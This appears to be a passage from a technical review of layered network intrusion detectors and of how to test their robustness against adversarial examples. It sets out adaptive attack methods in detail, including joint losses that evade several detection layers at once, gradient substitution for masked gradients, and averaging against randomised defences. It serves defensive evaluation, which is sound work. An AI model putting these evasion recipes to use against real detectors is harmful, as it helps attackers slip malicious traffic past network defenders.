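*Apollon* (Paya, Arroni and colleagues, 2024) uses Thompson sampling to choose among its classifiers. The system first sorts traffic into clusters of similar flows and trains a version of every classifier for each cluster. It counts how often each classifier has been right (S) and wrong (F). For each new flow, it draws a random number for every classifier from the probability distribution Beta(S + 1, F + 1) and uses the classifier with the highest draw. Draws for a classifier with 90 correct answers and 10 wrong ones are usually near 0.9, while draws for one with a short record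 vary widely, so the system still tries it now and then. Classifiers that tie for the highest draw decide together. *IDS-Anta* (2024) also uses Thompson sampling.

Routing uses one model's verdict for each flow, so it doesn't combine evidence from several models. If three models each miss 20% of attacks and flag 5% of benign flows, a system that picks one without regard to the flow will have the same two error rates, even when the models' errors are completely independent. Choosing the model more carefully can improve on the average model, but any further protection has to come from unpredictability, because an attacker who probes the system gets answers from different models and finds it harder to learn from them.

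Paya and colleagues tested this on CIC-IDS-2017 with attacks aimed at each classifier in turn and at the routed system. One of the attacks, W-GAN, trains a generator network to produce flows that the detector classifies as benign.

| Attack | Detection rate, best single model | Detection rate, Apollon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9996 | 0.94 |
| ZOO | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| W-GAN | 0 | 0.43 |

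Apollon's advantage under attack is large, but it performs much worse than a random forest on unaltered traffic, with an F1 of 0.77 compared with 0.999. Given Apollon's detection rate of 0.94, that F1 implies a precision of about 0.65, so roughly a third of its alerts were false.

The system was also more predictable than its design suggests. On the ordinary traffic it chose a random forest, alone or together with a decision tree, for about 68% of flows, so an alteration that fools both models would usually work. Paya and colleagues ran ZOO and HopSkipJump for at most 100 iterations and trained the generator for 100 passes, and they expect longer attacks to do better.

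The counts also pose a practical problem because they require knowing whether each answer was right. Labelled training data provide this, but on a live network the operator may learn a flow's true label late or never.

### When layers miss the same attacks

The 0.8% miss rate for three layers assumes that the layers miss attacks independently. If they all miss the same attacks, the any-layer rule misses 20%, the same as a single layer. If no attack escapes all three, it misses none. The majority rule can miss more attacks than any single layer does. If every attack that escapes any layer escapes exactly two, the majority rule misses 30%.

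Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, express the overlap between two detectors, A and B, as

P(both miss) = Q_A · Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here θ_A(x) is the probability that A misses attack x, and Q_A is the average of that probability over the attacks that arrive. The covariance term is positive when the attacks that are harder for A also tend to be harder for B, and negative when they tend to be easier for B.

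Suppose that half of all attacks are floods and half are password guessing, and that detectors A and B each miss 5% of the floods and 35% of the guessing, or 20% of attacks overall. If their misses are independent within each type of attack, ½ · 0.05² + ½ · 0.35² = 6.25% of attacks get past both, compared with 4% if their misses were independent overall. If B instead misses 35% of the floods and 5% of the guessing, only 1.75% get past both. Each detector still misses 20% overall, so a designer can't choose a good pair by ranking detectors separately.

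Littlewood and Strigini write that claims of independent failure are "rarely (if ever) correct". In experiments on software, programs written separately for the same task failed together much more often than independence would predict, though combined systems were still far more reliable on average than the individual programs. The layers of a learned intrusion detector are also likely to fail together, because they often use the same features and train on the same flows with the same labelling errors. *Agentic Security* describes an extreme case, in which the second stage contributes nothing because it repeats the first stage's answer wherever the first was wrong. Two prompts to the same language model can come close to this.

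### An attacker who optimises against every layer

The averages also assume a fixed mixture of attacks, but the attacker chooses the mixture. With the pair of detectors that are both weak against password guessing, an attacker who uses only password guessing gets 12.25% of attacks past both, about twice the average.

Most layers are deterministic, so each one always gives the same result for a particular altered flow. An attacker therefore needs to find only one useful alteration that all of them accept. The 0.8% is the share of unoptimised attacks that pass all three layers, and it puts no limit on how often a deliberate search succeeds. Even with blind guessing, 100 variants of an attack give a 55% chance that at least one will pass, if each has an independent 0.8% chance. An attacker with a good surrogate for the whole defence can test variants on it without raising an alert.

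Zaman and Shahzad (2026), in *SHIELD-IDS*, argue that their three layers make evasion substantially harder because an attacker must clear each one "independently". But an attacker can search for a single input that evades all the layers at once, and attacks on image classifiers have defeated combinations of weak defences in this way.

Extra layers can still help by shrinking the set of alterations that work. They add most when an alteration that gets a flow past one layer makes another layer more likely to flag the flow. Making a malicious flow resemble typical benign traffic can help it evade both a classifier and an anomaly detector, even though the two detect attacks differently. Multiplying the layers' separate miss rates doesn't show whether evading one makes it harder to evade another.

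### A stacked classifier with a second check

It can be hard to tell what a layer contributes. One example is the two-layer defence in *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues, 2026). In the first layer, seven classifiers of different kinds examine a flow, and a logistic regression makes the decision from their outputs. This arrangement, called stacking, can learn to give some models more weight than others, unlike a majority vote. If the result is "malicious", the decision is final.

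If the result is "benign", the flow goes to an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it. Soltani and colleagues trained it only on benign traffic, so it should reconstruct benign flows well and unfamiliar ones badly. The system flags the flow if the mean squared difference between its features and their reconstruction exceeds a threshold.

This cascade applies the any-layer rule. The autoencoder's threshold is the 95th percentile of its reconstruction errors on a validation set. If that set contains only benign traffic, the autoencoder flags about 5% of similar benign traffic, and the whole system's false-positive rate on that traffic can't be lower.

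Soltani and colleagues tested the system on unmodified traffic and on two kinds of altered traffic, neither of which was computed against the complete defence. They computed the first kind with FGSM on a separate neural network, so it is a transfer attack against the layered system. The second kind comes from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce malicious flows that a second network and three simple classifiers classify as benign.

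The F1 scores below compare the system with the strongest of the single models:

| Dataset and model | Unmodified | GAN | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15, two-layer system | 73.62 | 79.84 | 78.14 |
| UNSW-NB15, k-nearest neighbours | 81.47 | 81.99 | 83.01 |
| UNSW-NB15, neural network | 81.02 | 78.56 | 79.21 |
| NSL-KDD, two-layer system | 84.23 | 77.24 | 89.22 |
| NSL-KDD, k-nearest neighbours | 77.05 | 76.30 | 83.58 |
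| NSL-KDD, gradient boosting | 80.05 | 73.22 | 84.27 |

On UNSW-NB15, plain k-nearest neighbours, which labels a flow according to the most similar training flows, beats the layered system in every condition. Soltani and colleagues rank their system second under both attacks, but under FGSM the neural network also scores higher than their system. On NSL-KDD, the layered system has the highest F1 in every condition, leading by four to five points on unmodified and FGSM traffic and by just under one point under the GAN attack.

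Even that lead doesn't show that layering helps, because the proposed system's stacking classifier was trained on adversarial examples from GAN and FGSM attacks, while the single models were trained only on original traffic. A fair test would train k-nearest neighbours and gradient boosting on the same examples. Soltani and colleagues also describe a harder test, training on one attack and testing on the other, but no scores in their tables are labelled as coming from it.

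### Why a score can rise under attack

On UNSW-NB15, the system's F1 rises by six points under the GAN attack. An attack that alters only malicious flows can't improve how a detector classifies benign ones, so the increase needs an explanation.

The system's F1 is probably higher under the GAN attack because the test sets differ in something besides the alterations, such as which benign flows they contain or how many. The attack gets more malicious flows through, lowering the detection rate from 99.97% on unmodified traffic to 91.24%. With the same model and the same benign flows, F1 should have fallen as well. Plain k-nearest neighbours also scores higher under FGSM than without it, although it never trained on altered flows, which again suggests that the test sets differ. Soltani and colleagues call the datasets "augmented" but don't give the size or class balance of the altered sets.

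The FGSM result on NSL-KDD is also odd, because the detection rate rises from 92.99% to 100%, which means the alterations made malicious flows easier to detect. The system had been trained on FGSM examples and, like Alatawi's ensemble, may have detected the traces that FGSM leaves.

Soltani and colleagues don't report a false-positive rate for unmodified UNSW-NB15 traffic, but their other figures imply a high one. The system misses almost no attacks there, yet its accuracy is only 77.71%, so nearly all of its errors must be false alarms. These amount to 22% of all flows and a larger share of the benign ones.

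The reported recall of 73.95% allows a closer estimate. It is far below the detection rate, so it must be an average over both classes. If it is the plain average of the detection rate and the share of benign flows accepted, the system accepts only 48% of benign flows and flags about 52%. This assumes that the figures come from the same model and test set.

### What each part contributed

The study's ablation table, which gives results with parts of the system removed, helps to separate the effects. It reports detection rates on unmodified traffic:

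| Configuration | NSL-KDD | UNSW-NB15 |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking classifier | 72.42% | 86.05% |
| Stacking classifier and autoencoder | 77.80% | 86.23% |
| Stacking classifier with adversarial training | 90.29% | 99.78% |
| Both layers with adversarial training | 92.99% | 99.97% |

Adversarial training provides most of the improvement, adding 14 to 18 percentage points. The autoencoder adds 5.4 points on NSL-KDD before adversarial training and 2.7 points after it. On UNSW-NB15 it adds about 0.2 points in both cases.

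The UNSW-NB15 figures suggest that the two layers miss mostly the same attacks. Without adversarial training, the stacking classifier misses 13.95% of attacks, and the autoencoder recovers only 0.18 percentage points of that, or about one missed attack in 77. Flagging 5% of the missed attacks at random would recover 0.70 points, so the autoencoder seems no more likely to flag these attacks than benign traffic. The autoencoder adds much more on NSL-KDD, where it recovers about a fifth of the attacks that the stacking classifier misses.

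The table doesn't report false alarms, so it is unclear how many that contribution adds. Soltani and colleagues attribute the weaker UNSW-NB15 scores to the autoencoder, which rechecks every flow first labelled benign. A threshold that flags 5% of benign flows can't by itself explain a false-positive rate near 50%, unless the benign test flows differ greatly from those in the validation set. Adversarial training is a more likely cause. It adds malicious examples to the training data, which can make a classifier more likely to label any flow malicious. That would raise both the detection rate and the false-positive rate.

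## How an attack is adapted to a layered defence

Soltani and colleagues ran two attacks, but neither searched for a flow that both layers of their system would accept. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) calls an attacker static if they don't know about the defence and adaptive if they know how it works and can design the attack around it. Adaptive attacks have defeated many defences that looked strong against static ones, though nearly all the evidence comes from image recognition.

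### Turning the layers into one loss

The tester first writes down what the whole system must output for the attack to succeed. Let mᵢ(x) be layer i's score minus its threshold, so the layer flags x when mᵢ(x) > 0. Under the any-layer rule, an altered flow x′ gets through only if mᵢ(x′) ≤ 0 for every layer. Under a majority vote of three layers, at least two must accept the flow, and under the all-layer rule one is enough. In a cascade, only the layers that the flow reaches matter.

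Each condition then becomes a loss term that is zero when the layer accepts the flow and grows as the score rises above the threshold. For the any-layer rule the total is

L(x′) = w₁·max(m₁(x′), 0) + w₂·max(m₂(x′), 0) + …

The positive weights w keep a layer with large scores from dominating L. L is zero exactly when every layer accepts the flow, so the tester lowers it in small steps, as PGD does, while keeping x′ within the budget and among the records that real packets could produce. The tester then runs the result through the real system, with its actual thresholds and any randomness, and counts a success only if the whole system accepts it.

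For Soltani and colleagues' system, the loss would be

L(x′) = w₁·max(z(x′), 0) + w₂·max(R(x′) − τ, 0)

where z is the stacking classifier's score, positive for "malicious", R is the autoencoder's reconstruction error and τ is its threshold. A static attack on a classifier lowers something like the first term and ignores the second.

### A case with two features

Suppose a classifier flags a flow if x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.0, and a screen flags it if its distance from a typical benign flow at (0.2, 0.2) exceeds 0.6. The malicious flow starts at (0.9, 0.8). An attack designed to evade only the classifier, by lowering x₂ alone, ends at (0.9, 0.1), where the screen still flags the flow because its distance is about 0.71. An attack designed to evade both layers can end at (0.6, 0.4), where the distance is about 0.45 and neither layer flags the flow.

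| Flow | x₁ + x₂ | Distance from (0.2, 0.2) | Change from original (L2) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.8), original | 1.7 | 0.92 | 0 | both layers flag it |
| (0.9, 0.1), ignores the screen | 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.7 | the screen flags it |
| (0.6, 0.4), joint attack | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.5 | accepted |

With both weights set to 1, the joint loss at the original flow is 0.70 + 0.32 = 1.02. A step against the gradient, 0.1 times its length, moves the flow to (0.72, 0.63) and lowers the loss to 0.44. A second such step moves it to (0.55, 0.47) and lowers the loss to 0.02, and a much shorter third step brings the loss to zero.

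The joint attack needs a smaller change here partly because the other attack moves only one feature. If a static attack can move both features, the smallest change that reaches the classifier's boundary is 0.49, at (0.55, 0.45), and this flow also passes the screen. If the screen's limit is tightened from 0.6 to 0.4, the screen catches that flow, which is at distance 0.43, but a joint attack can still reach (0.50, 0.46) with a change of 0.52. In a static test, the screen would appear to stop the attack, but an informed attacker can still succeed by changing the flow about 5% more.

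If the loss omits the max functions, it just adds the two margins, and a large surplus on one layer can offset a failure on the other. At (0.8, 0.2), both layers barely accept the flow and the sum is 0. At (0.85, 0), the screen flags the flow, yet the sum is −0.07, so minimising it would favour the failed attack over the successful one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) call such a loss inconsistent and point out that an attack using one can fail even with a perfect optimiser.

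### Ten detectors merged with their classifiers

By 2017 researchers had largely failed to make image classifiers label adversarial examples correctly, and many were trying to detect the examples instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked ten detection methods from seven recent papers, with different levels of knowledge about the detector. They used two standard image sets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Their CW attack has no fixed limit on how much it can change an image and nearly always succeeds eventually, so the useful result is how much more a detector forces it to change the image.

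To attack a classifier and a detector together, they merged the two into one function with an extra class for "adversarial". If F(x)ⱼ are the classifier's raw scores for its N ordinary classes, and the detector's score D(x) is above 0 when it flags the image, the extra class receives the score

G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ F(x)ⱼ

Suppose the highest ordinary score is 8. If D is 0.5, the extra class scores 12 and the merged function chooses it. If D is −0.5, the extra class scores only 4, so the function chooses the ordinary class with the score of 8. An attack that makes the merged function choose a wrong ordinary class has therefore caused a misclassification and passed the detector.

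One of the ten methods trains a separate network to tell altered images from originals. On MNIST, it detected nearly all FGSM and JSMA examples and 98% of CW examples computed without regard to the detector. The CW attack succeeded every time against the merged function, with the average L2 distance rising from 2.05 without the detector to 2.31 with it.

Another detector switches off random parts of the network (dropout) and measures uncertainty by how much the predictions vary. The merged function failed at first, with the detector still catching 60% of the altered images. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to the uncertainty score, which depends on probabilities that vary by orders of magnitude, so no single weight balanced it against the other terms. They replaced the loss with an average over several fixed copies of the randomised network, and the attack then succeeded 98% of the time.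 A tester who had stopped after the first attempt would have reported that the defence worked. The detector still made the attack harder, raising the distance to about five times the original on CIFAR-10, and they considered it the only one of the ten not completely broken.

Five of the ten methods added no robustness against an attacker with full knowledge, three added a little, and two helped only on the simple digit images. One of the ten was itself a layered system, a cascade that accepts an image only if every stage accepts it. Against CW examples, its first stage detected 62% of altered digits but also flagged 37% of the originals. Because any stage could reject an image, the complete cascade flagged 92% of the originals, which made it unusable.

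Attackers didn't always need full knowledge of the trained detector. In one test, Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, trained a defended model on each half, and used one as a surrogate to attack the other. The attack transferred 98% of the time, with an average distance of 5.3, compared with 5.1 when neither model had the defence.

### Combining weak defences

He et al. tested whether several weak defences could be combined into a strong one. They attacked two systems whose parts were designed to complement each other, and a third assembled from unrelated detectors.

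Feature squeezing compares a classifier's outputs on the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and flags the image if the outputs differ too much. A second defence combines a general classifier with specialists trained on subsets of the classes. A third is assembled from three detectors and flags an image if any of them does. The attack on this third system used the highest of the three detector scores as D(x) and reused the merged function from the study of ten detectors.

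The attacks got past all three combinations. The table gives the average L2 distance that they needed:

| Defence | Images | No defence | Strongest part alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| General classifier and specialists | MNIST | 1.38 | not given | 2.50 |
| Any of three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | not given | 0.18 |

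(The undefended CIFAR-10 figures differ because the experiments used different networks.)

The combinations increased how much the attacker had to change the images, by more than 60% for the three detectors and 81% for the specialists. He et al. still judged the combinations ineffective because the changes remained small and often invisible.

In the second row of the table, attacks needed less distortion to beat feature squeezing than to beat its colour-reduction step alone. This is surprising, because an image that passes the combined check will usually fool the classifier on the colour-reduced copy too. The attack on colour reduction probably missed smaller changes that would have worked. Each distance is only the smallest that an attack found, so a large one may mean a poor search.

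He and colleagues also tested how often an image altered to evade one detector evaded the others. Images that fooled a detector that uses the network's inner layers also fooled a density-based detector 92% of the time, but the reverse happened only 18% of the time. They concluded that this transfer between detectors helps explain why combining them adds so little.

Images that evaded the density-based detector rarely happened to evade the others, but the joint attack still found images that all three accepted. Testing layers separately and finding that attacks don't transfer between them therefore doesn't show that the layers protect each other.

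### When the gradient is missing or misleading

All of these attacks depend on finding a direction in which to move the input. A defence can hide that direction without removing the inputs that fool it, which is known as gradient masking. Suppose a detector rounds each feature to one decimal place before classifying the flow. Moving a feature from 0.93 to 0.92 changes nothing, because both values become 0.9, so the computed gradient is zero. A gradient attack therefore leaves the input unchanged, although a larger move would still cross the decision boundary.

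*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) studies defences whose design makes the gradient useless to an attacker. Some contain steps like rounding or unstable arithmetic, some make random choices, and others repeat a computation so often that the gradient vanishes or explodes. The researchers developed or adapted methods to handle each problem.

Where a step has no useful gradient, the attacker can replace it with a differentiable stand-in. The defence still runs unchanged when computing the output, and the stand-in serves only to work out the gradient. If the detector computes f(g(x)), where g rounds the features, then g(x) is close to x, and the gradient of g is close to that of a function that leaves x alone. The attacker can therefore use

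∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x)

When an attack computes its gradient through a stand-in for one step of the defence, the resulting direction is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more iterations. Athalye and colleagues found that the attack worked much less well, or not at all, when the stand-in replaced the real step throughout and not just for the gradient. The stand-in must also resemble the step it replaces, and Tramèr and colleagues warn that the method doesn't work on every function without a gradient.

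A random defence calls for averaging. If r stands for the random choices made on one run, the attacker computes the gradient for n independent runs and takes the mean:

ĝ = (1/n) · Σ ∇ₓ L(f_rᵢ(x), y)

The attack has to average gradients at every step. Running several ordinary attacks and averaging their final results is much weaker, because each attack has already followed unreliable gradients.

An attacker can sometimes avoid repeated computations by changing variables. If a defence first pulls every input towards a set of typical inputs, the attacker searches only among inputs already in that set, which the pulling step leaves unchanged.

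An attacker can also query the complete system with ZOO or HopSkipJump, which don't require a gradient from any layer. Decision trees have no gradients, so testers often attack them with queries or surrogate models.

Athalye and colleagues applied the first three methods to nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers claimed that these defences withstood attackers with full access, but gave no proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and the other two relied on forms of adversarial training instead. The attacks reduced accuracy to 0% for four of the seven, 5% and 9% for two more, and 55% for the last. Some of the seven also added adversarial training, but they were tested without it.

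### Defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

By 2020 most papers proposing a new defence included an adaptive attack on it. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which had been tested this way, and got past every one. They chose defences that illustrated different ideas, so the result doesn't estimate how many defences fail overall. It does show that the label "adaptive" is poor evidence of a test's quality. They sent their results to the teams behind all thirteen defences, and twelve confirmed them.

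Six of the results give a sense of the range. The figures are for changes within a fixed L∞ budget on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that keeps only its largest internal outputs, with adversarial training | Accuracy | 50% | 0.16% |
| Detector that checks how scores react to noise | Detection rate | 71% | 0% |
| Ensemble that uses error-correcting codes | Accuracy | 57% | under 5% |
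| Averaging over mixtures with other images | Accuracy | about 57% | 44% |
| Random removal and reconstruction of pixels | Accuracy | 35% | 15% |
| Classifier with a detector for each class | Accuracy at 5% FPR | 30% | 11% |

Gradient masking can arise by accident, as it did in the ensemble. Its code applied logarithms and exponentials that largely cancelled out mathematically but made the gradients numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues eliminated most of the apparent robustness by removing these operations and choosing a better loss. They brought accuracy below 5% by running the attack from several starting points and aiming at each wrong class in turn.

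The last defence in the table is the closest to a layered detector. A classifier assigns the image a class, and the detector for that class then accepts or rejects it. The original adaptive attack first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among the detectors for the wrong classes. But only the detector for the chosen class affects the result, so the attack could use up its allowed perturbation on a different one. Tramèr and colleagues fixed the wrong class in advance, made the classifier choose it, and then raised only the matching detector's score. They initially expected this defence to withstand attack, and they couldn't reduce its accuracy to zero.

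An attack can also fail because its loss adds up too many terms. One defence rejected an image if adding noise changed its classification too much, or if pushing it across a decision boundary took too many steps. Its original evaluation used an attack whose loss had four terms, with almost no weighting between them. Tramèr and colleagues instead made an image that the classifier confidently got wrong, then searched along the line between that image and the original for a point that passed both checks. Their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector caught none of the adversarial images.

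Tramèr and colleagues used a different approach to defeat the noise-based detector in the second row of the table. They took an ordinary image of another class and altered the attacked image until the network gave both nearly the same raw scores. Any check that depends only on those scores then finds little unusual. The detector caught only 10% to 17% of these altered images, even before the researchers accounted for its noise.

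Two defences made adversarial training less effective. The network that keeps only its largest outputs scored close to zero even with adversarial training. The pixel-removal defence with adversarial training reached 32%, compared with over 40% for adversarial training alone. This is probably because the designers trained against attacks weakened by masked gradients, so training never included the examples that would fool the model.

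Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks. AutoAttack, an automated suite of attacks, had been run on four of the defences they studied and only partly succeeded against two that they broke completely. They also caution against relying on transfer attacks. In their experience even the best ones usually succeed less than half the time, so a failed transfer attack is weak evidence for a defence's claim of, say, 40% accuracy under attack.

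A review in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes a cycle in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks break them. It identifies adversarial training and certified defences as the ones that withstand these attacks, though both have serious limits.

### What carries over to network traffic

These studies dealt with images, except for one of the thirteen defences, which protects speech recognition by comparing the transcript of part of a recording with the transcript of the whole. This defence raised the median change the attacker needed from 41 to just 46, on a scale of 65,536 possible sound levels.

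The loss doesn't depend on pixels, so it applies directly to a detector that reads flow records. Traffic is in some ways easier to attack, because the attacker wants a single outcome, "benign", and doesn't need to try each wrong class in turn. A tester can also copy an ordinary input's internal scores by choosing a real benign flow and altering a malicious one until the network's internal values for the two match.

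Traffic constraints make other parts of adapting the attack harder. Feature extraction also has no useful gradient, and the attacker can't replace it with a function that returns its input unchanged, because it turns packets into a row of numbers. The tester needs a model of how each feature depends on the packets, like the one that Jin and Apostolaki give their solver. Searching along a line between two inputs can also produce impossible traffic, such as a flow of 3.5 packets at the midpoint between a flow of three and a flow of four.

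Images and network traffic differ most in how a larger change affects the attacker. On images, a combination of defences that forces the attacker to change the input 60% more has failed if people still can't see the change. On a network, a larger change may slow the attack. In the earlier worked example, a second layer that increased the necessary delay by 60% would stretch the flow from 300 seconds to 408, which might be too slow for a flood. A layer that looks useless on images could therefore stop some network attacks. To find out, a test would have to check whether the altered attack still works.

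### Two meanings of "adaptive"

Papers on intrusion detection also use "adaptive" for attacks that adjust to the target without being designed against its defence. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025) uses it for a method of choosing which features to alter. The attacker observes the detector only indirectly, and looks for sensitive features with causality analysis and change-point detection, which finds shifts in a data series. The paper also describes an "adaptive" version of JSMA by Sheatsley and colleagues that follows protocol rules and adjusts the direction of its changes. Neither use means that the attacker has studied a layered defence and written a loss for it.

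The distinction is less sharp when an attack gets its feedback from the complete system. PLAA's agent, for example, learns from a detector's output. If that output came from a layered system, the agent could learn to evade all the layers without being given any information about them. This would be a much better test than one on a surrogate, but the attack could still fail for reasons that an attack designer who knew the defence would have foreseen, such as randomness in the defence.

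In their review of the field, Ennaji and colleagues describe a defence by Roshan and colleagues that adds noise to the training data and applies feature squeezing at detection time. The defence worked against the CW attack, and the reviewers ask for tests with other attacks. Testing more standard attacks would be less informative than testing an attack that includes the squeezing step in its calculation, which is how He and colleagues evaded a version of feature squeezing on images.

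The published robustness figures for several layered intrusion detectors do not come from tests designed against the whole defence. Alatawi computed attacks on other models, as did Soltani and colleagues. Paya and colleagues ran ZOO and HopSkipJump against Apollon itself, but these are general-purpose query attacks, and Apollon chooses its classifiers partly at random. Tramèr and colleagues note that such attacks do poorly against randomised defences, so some of Apollon's improvement over a single model under HopSkipJump may come from disrupting the attack rather than from removing the flows that would evade detection.

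An attack designed for Apollon would account for how it chooses. If the system uses classifier k for a share pₖ of similar flows, and Lₖ is the loss for evading that classifier, the tester would minimise

L(x′) = Σ pₖ · Lₖ(x′)

and then submit each altered flow many times to measure how often it gets through. Most of the effort would go into fooling the random forest and the decision tree on which Apollon mainly relied.

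## Checks that show whether a robustness test worked

An attack on a detector can have a low success rate because the defence is strong or because the tester ran the attack badly. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) lists checks that help to tell the two apart, each included because it would have exposed the flaw in several earlier tests.

They also warn against using the list to score defences. A useless defence could satisfy every item, and the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defences at the time, doesn't satisfy them all. Passing a check is weak evidence on its own, but failing one is a reason to look for a fault in the test.

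### What the test has to state

A robustness claim needs a threat model, which sets out the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, it is unclear what result would disprove the claim. For an intrusion detector, the attacker might aim to get a malicious flow classified as benign and be able to delay their own packets by up to a minute. An attack that needs an hour's delay wouldn't disprove a robustness claim under this threat model, though it might show that the defence has limited practical value.

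Carlini and colleagues assume by default that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may still keep something secret, as a cryptographer keeps a key, if it is easy to replace after a leak and queries can't reveal it. Apollon's random choice of classifier meets both conditions because the system chooses again for each flow. A secret choice of features arguably isn't easy to replace, since changing it means retraining the detector.

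The NIST taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) provides standard terms for stating a threat model. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It also outlines the limits of widely used defences and lists evaluation among the field's key challenges. But the guidance is voluntary, and it doesn't recommend how much risk to accept, such as whether a 4% attack success rate is low enough, because that depends on the use.

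### Comparisons with a predictable result

Some attacks should always do at least as well as others. If an attack that should be stronger does worse in a test, it probably missed changes that would have worked.

| Comparison | Expected result | Possible cause if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| PGD and FGSM | PGD succeeds at least as often | Bad step size or misleading gradients |
| Larger and smaller budget | Success rises with the budget | The search gets stuck |
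| Gradient attack and random noise of the same size | The gradient attack succeeds more often | The gradients carry no useful information |
| Gradient attack and query or transfer attack | The gradient attack succeeds more often | Gradient masking |
| Adaptive and static attack | The adaptive attack succeeds at least as often | An unsuitable loss |
| Twice as many iterations | Success stays the same | The tester stopped too early |

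PGD can start with the FGSM step and keep the best result it finds, so a well-run PGD attack shouldn't do worse than FGSM. Likewise, an attacker who knows the defence can use any static attack unchanged, so a well-run adaptive attack shouldn't do worse than a static one.

A larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, so the detector's worst-case performance can't improve as the budget grows. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the attack's success rate against its budget and extending the plot until the attack always succeeds. An attack in feature space should eventually reach that point, because a large enough budget lets the attacker turn the malicious record into a copy of a benign one. The success rate of an attack on real traffic may level off earlier, since delaying or padding packets can't make every attack look benign.

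Random noise is a useful comparison because it needs no gradients, and Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random changes per input. But random noise is a poor substitute for an attack. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random trials have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

Carlini's *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* suggests 1,000 iterations as a safe starting point for attacks like PGD, arguing that no reasonable threat model allows an attacker 100 iterations but not 1,000. That is true when attackers compute on their own machines, but a lower limit can be realistic if every iteration requires queries to a live detector.

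PGD is expected to be stronger than FGSM when both attacks are tested on the model used to compute them, with the same flows and the same budget. In a transfer test, FGSM can be stronger because PGD may fit its changes so closely to the surrogate model that they work less well on the target. This reversal doesn't prove that the tester made an error, but the result is not the worst case.

### Counting the worst attack on each flow

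Suppose that PGD gets 30 of 100 malicious flows past a detector, ZOO gets 25 past it, and 10 flows are in both groups. The average success rate is 27.5%, but an attacker who tries both attacks gets 45 flows through. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting this per-example rate, which for n flows is

ASR = (1/n) · Σᵢ maxₐ s(a, xᵢ)

where s(a, xᵢ) is 1 if attack a gets flow xᵢ past the whole system and 0 otherwise.

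The average attack success rate (ASR) can be much lower than the success rate of an attacker who tries every attack. Alatawi's ensemble of adversarially trained trees has an average ASR of 3% across eight attacks, which is the success rate of an attacker who picks one of them at random. An attacker who tries all eight succeeds 27% of the time, the same rate as ZOO alone.

Adding more attacks to a test helps only if they differ from one another. Some studies run the basic iterative method alongside PGD, but the two are nearly the same attack, except that PGD starts from a random point. Carlini and colleagues also caution against testing a defence only with the attacks used to train it, because this is likely to overestimate its robustness.

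Readers can rarely run the missing comparisons themselves unless the researchers release their code and trained models. Carlini and colleagues report that when Athalye and colleagues examined the ICLR 2018 defences, rebuilding the defences took five times as long as testing them.

### How AMDS combines three signals

*AMDS* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) tests a layered detector with seven standard attacks and two adaptive ones, and gives enough detail to apply several of the checks.

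AMDS starts with six classifiers: a decision tree, a random forest, two boosted-tree models, a logistic regression and a small neural network. They sort each flow into one of seven classes, benign or one of six kinds of attack. The system then computes three signals that might reveal tampering:

- Entropy measures the ensemble's uncertainty. It is −Σ p_c · log p_c, where p_c is the ensemble's probability for class c, and it is zero when the ensemble is certain.
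- Disagreement is the variance of the six models' probabilities for a class, averaged over the seven classes.
- Anomaly is the Mahalanobis distance from the average benign training flow. This distance takes into account how much each feature normally varies and which features vary together.

AMDS rescales the signals to between 0 and 1 and combines them into a suspicion score:

score = α · entropy + β · disagreement + γ · anomaly

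Olukola and Rahimi chose the weights that best separated clean flows from altered ones. If the anomaly signal is above 0.5, AMDS treats the attack as one that shifted the features without using gradients and applies the weights (0.443, 0.187, 0.370). Otherwise, it treats the attack as gradient-based and applies (0.294, 0.452, 0.253), which gives disagreement the largest weight. AMDS flags the flow if the score exceeds a threshold set to flag 10% of clean validation flows.

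If the ensemble's highest class probability exceeds 0.85 and disagreement is below 0.15, AMDS accepts the ensemble's prediction and labels the flow clean without scoring it. This fast path handled 76.5% of the flows in the test. AMDS scores the rest and passes only the flagged ones to a final stage, which gives more weight to the classifiers that did best against the suspected type of attack.

As in other cascades, a flow that the early stage confidently misclassifies never reaches the later ones. If AMDS works as described, the disagreement condition doesn't prevent this, because disagreement can never reach the limit of 0.15. Disagreement is greatest when each of the six models is certain of a different class. Each of those six classes then has a variance of 5/36, and the average over all seven classes is 0.12 (or 0.14 with the sample variance formula). The condition could stop a flow from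 skipping the later stages only if the code rescales disagreement first.

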